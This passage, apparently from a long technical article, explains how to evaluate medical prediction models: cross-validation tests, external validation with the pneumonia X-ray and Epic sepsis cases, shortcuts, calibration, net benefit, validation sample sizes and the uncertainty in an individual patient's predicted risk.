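Researchers can compare two methods by pooling each method's predictions across folds. After one round of cross-validation, every patient has one prediction from each method, so the sample size is the number of patients rather than the number of folds. McNemar's test then compares the methods using the patients whom only one of them classified correctly. DeLong's test compares their AUCs and accounts for both methods having ranked the same patients. Jafrasteh and colleagues found that the results of both tests depended less on the number of folds than the t-test results did.

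The tests treat the pooled predictions as if they came from one fixed model for each method. O'Connell and Speiser point out that DeLong's formula covers only the uncertainty from the test patients. It leaves out the variation from training on other patients, so a significant result is weaker evidence that one learning procedure is better than another.

Pooling can also distort the AUC, because the pooled AUC compares risks predicted by different models. An extreme example is leave-one-out cross-validation of a useless model that gives everyone the average risk in its training set. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. Leaving out an ill patient leaves 49 ill patients among the other 99, so the predicted risk is 49/99, or 0.495. Leaving out a healthy patient leaves 50, so the predicted risk is 50/99, or 0.505. Every ill patient therefore gets a lower risk than every healthy one, and the pooled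 AUC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected of a useless model.

Calculating the AUC within each fold avoids this, but it uses only pairs of patients in the same fold. According to O'Connell and Speiser, the resulting noise grows with the number of folds. They discuss an alternative, leave-pair-out cross-validation, in which each test set has one ill and one healthy patient. With 50 of each, that takes 2,500 training runs, too many for most deep networks.

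In the experiments with the paired classifiers, the ordinary t-test had the highest positive rate overall and DeLong's test the lowest. A high rate could come from false alarms or from a greater ability to detect real differences, so this ranking does not show which test is best. The ranking also changed with the number of folds and the size of the random vector.

### Choosing the folds after seeing the result

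A researcher who wants a significant result can try several combinations of folds, repetitions and tests and report only the one that produces it. This is a form of p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until its p-value falls below 0.05. Readers would have trouble noticing because no number of folds is standard. Jafrasteh and colleagues searched the medical literature and found studies using every number from 2 to 10, and many using more than 20.

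One study tested how the choice of folds, repetitions and statistical test affects whether two classifiers differ significantly. It compared five ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and a small neural network, using 25 combinations of folds and repetitions and four tests, which gave 100 comparisons for each pair. In the ABCD dataset, every pair differed significantly in at least one comparison, but none did in all 100.

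Some of those differences were real. In ABCD, the best classifier had an accuracy of 72% and the worst 59%, and a comparison that missed this gap was probably too weak. The results for Alzheimer's disease are more troubling because some combinations gave significant differences even though all five classifiers had accuracies between 78% and 80% on 444 people. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of those people, a 2-point difference in accuracy is well within the 95% margin of about ±3.6 points, even before accounting for variation in training.

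Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend using McNemar's or DeLong's test consistently and deciding in advance how large an improvement would be meaningful. They reject the common advice to use five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation as a standard. The benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues supports rejecting it, because the scheme trains each model on only half the data and its confidence intervals often did not contain the true error.

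### When to use cross-validation and how to report it

Cross-validation is usually the best option when a dataset is too small for a single split into training and test sets. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, testing on a single 20% of the data gave confidence intervals about 2.2 times as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation. The cross-validation intervals need to be widened to correct them, but even then, testing on every patient is usually more informative than testing on a fifth of them. Cross-validation also suits comparisons of learning procedures, because it trains each procedure several times on different sets of patients.

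A hospital about to install a particular network needs a separate test set, which measures that network's performance directly and allows a simple confidence interval. If the hospital has data from thousands of patients, setting some aside takes little away from training, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues consider a single split increasingly reasonable as datasets grow. With only 100 patients, it may have to use cross-validation during development, then collect data from new patients to test the network before relying on it.

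When researchers compare methods on small datasets, more folds or repetitions are no substitute for more data. Varoquaux argues that at the sample sizes typical of brain imaging, the only sound way to show that a method is better is to test it on several datasets. He admits that some of his own earlier results did not hold up on other datasets.

Researchers should fix the folds, the number of repetitions and the statistical test before they see any scores, and report how many pipelines they tried. They should use a new seed for each training run and state whether they tuned within each training set. If they report the standard deviation across folds, they need to label it as such and give a corrected interval beside it.

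The team with 100 patients and 25 random splits could fairly report that its learning procedure, trained on 90 patients, had an average accuracy of 75%, with an approximate 95% interval from 64% to 86%. If the team also trained a final network on all 100 patients, it should add that nobody has yet tested that network.

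## Testing models at other hospitals and at later dates

Cross-validation or a test set from one hospital shows how well a model works on more patients like those in the data. Another hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who apply a diagnosis more readily, and the original hospital will itself change over the years. External validation shows how much these differences matter by testing the model on patients from another place (geographic validation) or a later period (temporal validation). For example, *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues, 2023) used temporal validation to test a network developed with X-rays from 9,860 patients on X-rays from 5,893 more recent patients.

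### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs were:

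| Training images | New patients from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on internal data, far higher than the others, because the test mixed the two groups of patients. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai, about the same as for the networks trained on one hospital. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861.

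Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean that the combined training made it worse. However, only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The small number of cases also weakens the finding that the other two networks did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where they were trained. The NIH network's 95% interval in Indiana was 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a drop of 0.1.

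To test whether the link between hospital and disease was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The link clearly raised the internal AUC. It probably also lowered the one in Indiana, but the 39 cases there are too few to be sure.

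### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in a particular dataset without being a sign of the disease. Training on a single hospital does not prevent shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a network could have used the type of scanner to predict pneumonia. This would have improved its score on an internal test, because scanner type was linked to pneumonia in the test patients too. Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention a similar problem with photographs of skin lesions, where dermatologists sometimes draw markings beside the lesion.

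Researchers can look for shortcuts without data from another hospital by comparing patients who are alike in other respects. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test of a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random test set. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is almost chance. Age and falls are legitimate evidence of a fracture, but a doctor already knows about them and wants the network to find the fracture in the image.

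The danger is greatest when images of ill and healthy people come from different places. If a dataset took all its COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital and all its other X-rays from a second, a network could reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising the hospital. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 62 studies of COVID-19 models, which found none with potential for clinical use, and Wu and colleagues cite work that found leakage in COVID-19 detection models. These reviews judged how researchers had built and tested the models. They show that the published scores were not good evidence that the models would work at another hospital, but not that every model would have failed there.

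### Models that match internally and diverge elsewhere

Suppose that at one hospital, a shadow on the lung correctly indicates whether a patient has pneumonia 90% of the time, and so does the type of scanner, because doctors use the portable one for the sickest patients. A network that relies on either one is then 90% accurate. A second hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. The network that relies on the scanner predicts pneumonia for every patient there and is right 10% of the time, while the network that relies on the shadow may still be right 90% of the time.

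Researchers call this underspecification because the training data and the internal score do not determine which of the two networks the developers will get. Unlike in predictive multiplicity, the networks' average performance diverges once the patients or the equipment change. If the shadow and the scanner always occurred together at the first hospital, the networks would agree about every patient there, so comparing their predictions internally could not distinguish them.

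Two studies described earlier fit this pattern, though both comparisons are too small to be strong evidence. Albzour's two classifiers of blood cells performed almost equally well in cross-validation but differed more on cells from other people. When Kutlusan and Li repeated a training run, the Dice score changed more on images from other institutions than on the tuning set.

Developers can check for underspecification by training several networks with different seeds and testing them all on outside data. If they use the results to choose a network, they need patients from yet another hospital to measure its performance.

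### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

Even a model without shortcuts can be much less useful at another hospital if the disease is rarer there. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 patients at the pneumonia prevalence of each hospital in Zech and colleagues' study.

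| | Mount Sinai, 34.2% ill | NIH, 1.2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 3,420 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,736 | 96 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 6,580 | 9,880 |
| Wrongly flagged | 658 | 988 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 81% | 9% |

The share in the last row is the positive predictive value. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

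Positive results are usually correct at the first hospital, but ten out of eleven are false alarms at the second, even though the model is no worse at recognising pneumonia there. Negative results are more reliable at the second hospital, where 99.7% are correct, compared with 90% at the first.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their Mount Sinai network to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases at each hospital. Its specificity was 43% at Mount Sinai and 18% at NIH, and its positive predictive value fell from 48% to 1.4%. Nearly all of that fall came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at NIH, which alone would have reduced the value to about 2%.

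The AUC depends on how much the patients differ from each other, though not on prevalence. Ranking a healthy 20-year-old below a frail 90-year-old is easier than ranking two frail 90-year-olds. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in external data. The external patients came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore reflected the similarity of the trial patients rather than a fault in the models.

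### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's extreme response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, not a deep network, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it and several groups have tested it independently.

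Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's information sheet had reported an AUC of 0.76 or more, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

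In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the threshold was low and suited a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model might have helped the 183 patients. The point about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on a threshold. On the separate question of whether doctors' use of the alerts helps patients, Epic (2021) cites a study that found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes.

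The labels may explain much of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told interviewers that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a 2024 study in which the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure was 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

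Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
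|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one in every system. The old one's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. However, the thresholds do not transfer between systems. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

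All four systems had tuned the model, so the study does not show how well it works without tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). This result suggests tuning is not essential for ranking patients, though it comes from only one health system.

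Published AUCs for sepsis models are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the design of the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same predictions for 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The choice of patients mattered even more. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and the model could easily rank them below the patients with sepsis. The 2021 Michigan study included only admitted patients, so its AUC of 0.63 came from a harder test than those in many later studies.

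Researchers can also evaluate a model once per hospital stay or at each prediction. Tuttle and colleagues first used one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave the AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked at each hour of the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method leaves out false alerts that occur long before a patient develops sepsis, so the second is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts experiences.

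### Changes over time

A model can become inaccurate at the hospital where it once worked. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors, while anaesthesia and care had improved. The AUC did not steadily decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Models of kidney injury developed on US veterans' records from 2003 showed the same pattern over the next nine years.

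Changes can also be sudden. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, alerts from Epic's first sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

### Predicting the response to schizophrenia treatment

External tests can fail even when researchers measure everyone in much the same way. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024) used data from several clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond. The models were highly accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance on patients from other trials. Training on pooled data from all but one trial did not improve predictions for the remaining one. An earlier conference abstract, *Why Validation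 Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), described a similar analysis of five trials with 1,511 patients and 125 predictors, including symptom scales, blood tests and vital signs.

The number of predictors may be part of the explanation. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that models with 33 informative predictors generalised after training on 384 patients. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the models did not generalise even with 1,414 training patients. The extra predictors often improved the score on the training data, so a team that relied on this score would have had reason to include them.

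Other models have since passed an external test. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) developed models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 people with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. The balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 63.5% to 65.7%, compared with 62.4% to 69% in cross-validation. This suggests that treatment response can sometimes be predicted across groups of patients. But the models were only modestly accurate even in cross-validation, and they predicted a different outcome from the one in the 2018 abstract, which was a 25% improvement in symptoms after four weeks.

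### How large the drop is and how often researchers look for it

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* estimates how much AUC drops in external testing across medical imaging. This 2026 audit covers 100 studies that reported both an internal and an external AUC. The median drop was 0.09 for each of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans, and about half of the studies had drops between 0.05 and 0.12. In a few CT studies, the external score was higher. The median is plausible given the drops of 0.055 and 0.085 between NIH and Mount Sinai, but the audit is weak evidence because its search of the medical literature found exactly 100 records and excluded none, which is hard to believe of such a broad search.

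The audit also used 13 characteristics, such as the number of training images and the type of network, to predict the size of each drop. The predictions were worse than guessing the average drop every time. The audit attributes this to poor reporting, but 100 studies may be too few to find a pattern among 13 characteristics.

Most studies have no external test. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) searched nine leading journals of medical informatics and found that 3.7% of articles on machine learning from 2010 to 2023 reported external validation. Almost all of these (232 of 239) came from the last five years. The percentage is rough because the search looked for phrases such as "external validation" only in titles, abstracts and keywords, so it would have missed a paper that mentioned a second hospital only in its main text.

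Reviews based on reading each paper find more external tests, but the result depends on what they count as external. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) reviewed seven models for patients with infections related to peritoneal dialysis and found that 14% had been externally validated under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found only seven externally validated models for heart damage from certain cancer drugs, most tested on small samples.

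With so few tests, nobody knows the typical drop in performance across all models. The published drops may be too small if developers leave out external tests that went badly, or too large if independent researchers prefer to test models they already suspect. Many models cannot be tested. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* could test only 24 of 131 published models for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, because papers described the models poorly or the available data lacked some of the predictors. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models* could test only 6 of 53 models for a lung disease of premature babies.

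### Whether external validation proves that a model works

Marconi and Cabitza want external validation to be required for responsible research rather than left to the choice of developers and reviewers. They would consider a model externally valid if statistical tests or confidence intervals show that its performance remains stable across other hospitals, regions or periods. The pneumonia and hip fracture networks support their case, because both had serious faults that ordinary internal tests did not reveal.

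Van Calster and colleagues also want more external tests but argue that no number of them can make a model "validated". They cite a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but results varied so much that the AUC in a new group could be expected to lie anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A test at one more hospital might therefore have made the model look good or bad, depending on the hospital. Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model, since developers could meet the requirement by reporting one favourable result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that readers may wrongly take the word "validated" to mean that a model is approved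 for clinical use.

Testing a model elsewhere can be worthwhile even when a hospital builds it only for its own patients. Wu and colleagues raise the further objection that some models do not need to generalise. But if such a model fails badly at a hospital with a different scanner, it may be relying on a shortcut that will also fail when the first hospital replaces its scanner.

A claim that a model works widely needs tests at more hospitals. One successful external test is weak evidence for it, and a non-significant drop in performance on a small sample is weaker still. Van Calster and colleagues recommend collecting data from several hospitals from the start and leaving each one out of training in turn to test the model on it, which shows how much performance varies between hospitals.

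### Local testing and monitoring

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, regardless of the evidence from elsewhere. The results for Epic's second version support this, because the four health systems needed such different thresholds. A common rule of thumb, however, is to test on at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in Indiana, a hospital needs at least 10,000 X-rays with reliable labels. A small hospital may have to rely on results from similar hospitals.

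A hospital can run the model silently, storing its predictions without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months and saw no decline in the weekly AUC, though that is short compared with the ten years over which EuroSCORE drifted. Once the model is in use, a hospital can track the number of alerts, the AUC and the agreement between predicted and observed risks. If only the agreement deteriorates, recalibration may be enough.

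Monitoring becomes harder after staff start to act on the predictions. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can appear correct simply because it prompted those orders. Sepsis rates in the four systems, however, stayed close to their historical levels. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

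## What a clinical decision needs from reported uncertainty

Suppose a doctor treats patients when their risk of a serious complication is at least 10%. A model gives one patient a risk of 12%. Its developers report an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.88, measured at the doctor's own hospital. The doctor needs to know whether about 12 in 100 patients with this prediction have the complication, and how different the 12% would have been if the developers had built the model differently. The hospital also needs evidence that following the model is better than treating everyone or no one.

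The AUC and its interval provide none of this. Halving every predicted risk would leave both unchanged, but the patient's predicted risk would be 6% and the doctor would not treat. The interval depends mostly on the number of test patients, so it can be narrow even if retraining the model would often change this patient's treatment. The AUC also covers every possible threshold, so it does not show how many patients the doctor would treat unnecessarily at the 10% threshold or how many complications the doctor would miss.

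### Calibration

The simplest check, calibration in the large, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. EuroSCORE failed it in 2011, when its average prediction was almost three times the death rate. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong for almost everyone if its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

The calibration slope detects a common form of this problem. Researchers convert each predicted risk p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and fit the equation

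log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope, b, is 1 if the predictions are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which is typical of models that have learned chance patterns in a small training set. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 25%, and a predicted risk of 90% to a true risk of 75%.

A calibration curve shows the observed risk at every level of predicted risk. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.2, the 95% interval for the actual risk ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. A doctor who offers extra treatment at a risk of 0.25 would probably have wrongly withheld it from these patients. At a predicted risk of 0.8, the interval was 0.78 to 1.00, so the model may have been accurate there.

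Deep learning papers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the N patients into bins by predicted risk and average the gaps between predicted and observed risk:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |observed risk in bin b − average predicted risk in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b. The ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 12% and 20 of them fall ill, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 18% and 10 fall ill. With one bin from 10% to 20%, the average prediction and the observed risk are both 15%, so the ECE is 0. With separate bins for the two groups, the ECE is 0.08.

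Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If 1,000 patients all have risks close to 10% and the model is perfectly calibrated, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.02 with 100 patients per bin and 0.07 with 10. ECEs are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different bins or test set sizes. The ECE also averages over all patients, most of whom may have risks far from the decision threshold. For classifiers with several possible answers, researchers often calculate the ECE from the model's confidence in its top answer, which may not be the disease the doctor is concerned about.

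### Recalibration

If a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, a hospital can often correct them without retraining the model. When only the average predicted risk is wrong, the hospital can multiply every patient's odds by the same number. For EuroSCORE in 2011, that number would have been roughly 0.35, changing a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%.

When the slope is wrong too, the hospital can estimate a and b from its own patients and apply the equation above to each new prediction. Temperature scaling, common in deep learning, changes only the slope. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more patients to avoid fitting noise.

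If b is positive, recalibration does not change the order of patients by predicted risk, so it cannot help a model that ranks them badly. It can also leave the risks wrong for a subgroup if errors there cancel out errors elsewhere. Developers need to test the recalibrated model on patients they did not use for recalibration, or its calibration will look better than it is.

### Net benefit

Whether following the model is worthwhile depends on how the harm of unnecessary treatment compares with the benefit of necessary treatment. The doctor's threshold implies an answer. At a risk of exactly 10%, treating and not treating are equally good, so one necessary treatment must do as much good as nine unnecessary ones do harm. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine true and false positives:

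Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × z/(1 − z)

TP is the number of patients treated who would have had the complication, FP the number treated who would not, n the number of patients, and z the threshold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would have the complication without treatment:

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
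| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Follow the model | 80 | 200 | 0.058 |
| Follow the model with every risk halved | 60 | 90 | 0.050 |

The model's net benefit is 80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.058, which is equivalent to treating 58 patients per 1,000 who need it and nobody who doesn't. The last row assumes that the original model was well calibrated and that 130 patients had predicted risks between 10% and 20%, 20 of whom had the complication. Halving the predicted risks leaves these patients untreated and lowers the net benefit, although the AUC stays the same.

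Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0 here because the threshold equals the share of patients who have the complication. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.053, and the model would have to beat that. Researchers therefore often plot a decision curve, which shows each strategy's net benefit over the range of thresholds doctors might reasonably choose.

Net benefit leaves out the cost of running the model and any extra tests it needs. The calculation also assumes that doctors follow the model's advice and that treatment helps high-risk and low-risk patients equally. A hospital would need a trial to check these assumptions.

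### How many patients a validation study needs

A validation study has to be large enough to measure calibration and net benefit precisely. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a method by Riley and others for choosing the sample size. Researchers set target standard errors for overall calibration, the calibration slope, the AUC and net benefit, calculate how many patients each target requires, and recruit enough to meet them all.

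For calibration in the large, the number of patients is approximately

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of patients who have the outcome and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted events. For outcomes that affect 10% of patients, some typical targets require:

| Target for the 95% interval | Approximate number of patients |
|---|---|
| Observed/predicted ratio of 1, interval from 0.8 to 1.25 | 700 |
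| Observed/predicted ratio of 1, interval from 0.9 to 1.11 | 3,100 |
| Calibration slope of 1, margin of ±0.2 | 1,100 |
| Net benefit of 0.058, margin of ±0.01 | 3,000 |

The figure for the slope assumes a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.8. The last row uses the model from the earlier example. A study that followed the common rule of thumb of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group would have 1,000 to 2,000 patients in total, roughly enough for the slope but not for the stricter targets.

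Measuring calibration close to the threshold can take even more patients. To estimate an actual risk of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, researchers need about 380 patients with predictions near 10%. If one patient in ten has such a prediction, the study needs 3,800 patients in total.

### Whether more data would change the decision to adopt a model

A hospital may have to decide whether to use a model before anyone has run a study that large. Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 17,796 patients from outside the United States in the GUSTO-I trial and imagined that only 500 US patients were available to validate it. At a 2% risk threshold for more aggressive treatment, the net benefit was 0.0692 for the model and 0.0672 for treating everyone.

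The model's lead of 0.0020 over treating everyone is so small that one more death among the patients below the threshold would have nearly eliminated it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so treating everyone could have been the better strategy.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such an interval. Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider confidence intervals a questionable guide to this kind of decision. Doctors have to treat patients one way or another, so they should use the strategy with the highest expected net benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. The uncertainty matters for a separate decision, which is whether to collect more data. To estimate how much more data could help, the researchers calculated the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

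1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the 500 patients and calculate the net benefit of the model and of treating everyone.
2. Treat these figures as the truth and note which strategy is best. Treating no one always scores 0.
3. Record how much better the best strategy is than following the model. In one sample, the model scored 0.0936 and treating everyone scored 0.1010, so the gain was 0.0074. If the model is best, the gain is 0.
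4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the gains.

The model was best in 75.9% of the samples, and the average gain was 0.0005, equivalent to half a true positive or 24.5 avoided false positives per 1,000 patients. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that is 400 more true positives or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that another validation study seems justified, since such studies often use existing data and cost little. A hospital that treats 200 heart attacks a year would gain the equivalent of only one true positive every ten years.

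With all 23,034 US patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold fell to zero. The calculation covers only the uncertainty from the number of patients, so this doesn't mean that the model would be useful today. The trial took place in the early 1990s, when treatment was different. The method can also behave oddly when few patients are below the threshold. At a 1% threshold, the estimated value of more information rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500 patients.

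Perfect information is an upper limit that no real study can reach. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) therefore developed ways to estimate the expected gain from a study of a given size. A funder could compare that gain with the cost of recruiting the patients.

### Kinds of uncertainty in one patient's risk

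Even a model with a clear net benefit can give an uncertain risk for a particular patient. With a predicted risk of 12%, the patient may or may not have the outcome, and the 12% itself depends on the training patients, the random seed and the developers' choices. The prediction may also be wrong if the patient is unlike the people in the training data, for example because they have a rare disease or were scanned on a different type of scanner.

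Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a predicted risk describes a group of people with the same predictor values. A woman may belong to a group with a 12% risk when the model uses her age and blood pressure, and to one with a 20% risk when it also uses her family history. Both figures can be correct, so it is not obvious what her "true" risk would be.

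Barreñada and colleagues measured how much one patient's predicted risk can vary, using models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They generated artificial training data from patient records in Leuven, Belgium, and kept 100 real patients for testing. They first fitted a logistic regression with six predictors separately to each of 100 training samples. The middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 0.22 on average when each sample had 400 patients, and 0.04 when each had 10,000.

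They then tried 33 choices of model type and settings, six ways of measuring predictors and handling missing data, and training data from each of three hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö). With 100 samples for each combination, this made 59,400 models. Even with 10,000 training patients, the average span was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient, compared with 12% when each model had 400 training patients. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93.

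The span of 0.39 covers almost the whole range across 59,400 models, some of which came from other countries or used less suitable settings, so it is not an estimate of how much two careful teams at the same hospital would typically differ. However, all the models used the same six predictors, and real teams might choose different ones. The result still shows that a larger training set mainly reduces the uncertainty from sampling patients.

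*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, an earlier study of heart disease in England, found the same problem on a national scale. It estimated that 3.8 million patients could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model. Most of these cases depended on whether the model accounted for the change in heart disease rates over time. The usual measures of average performance did not show this instability.

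### Bayesian methods and ensembles

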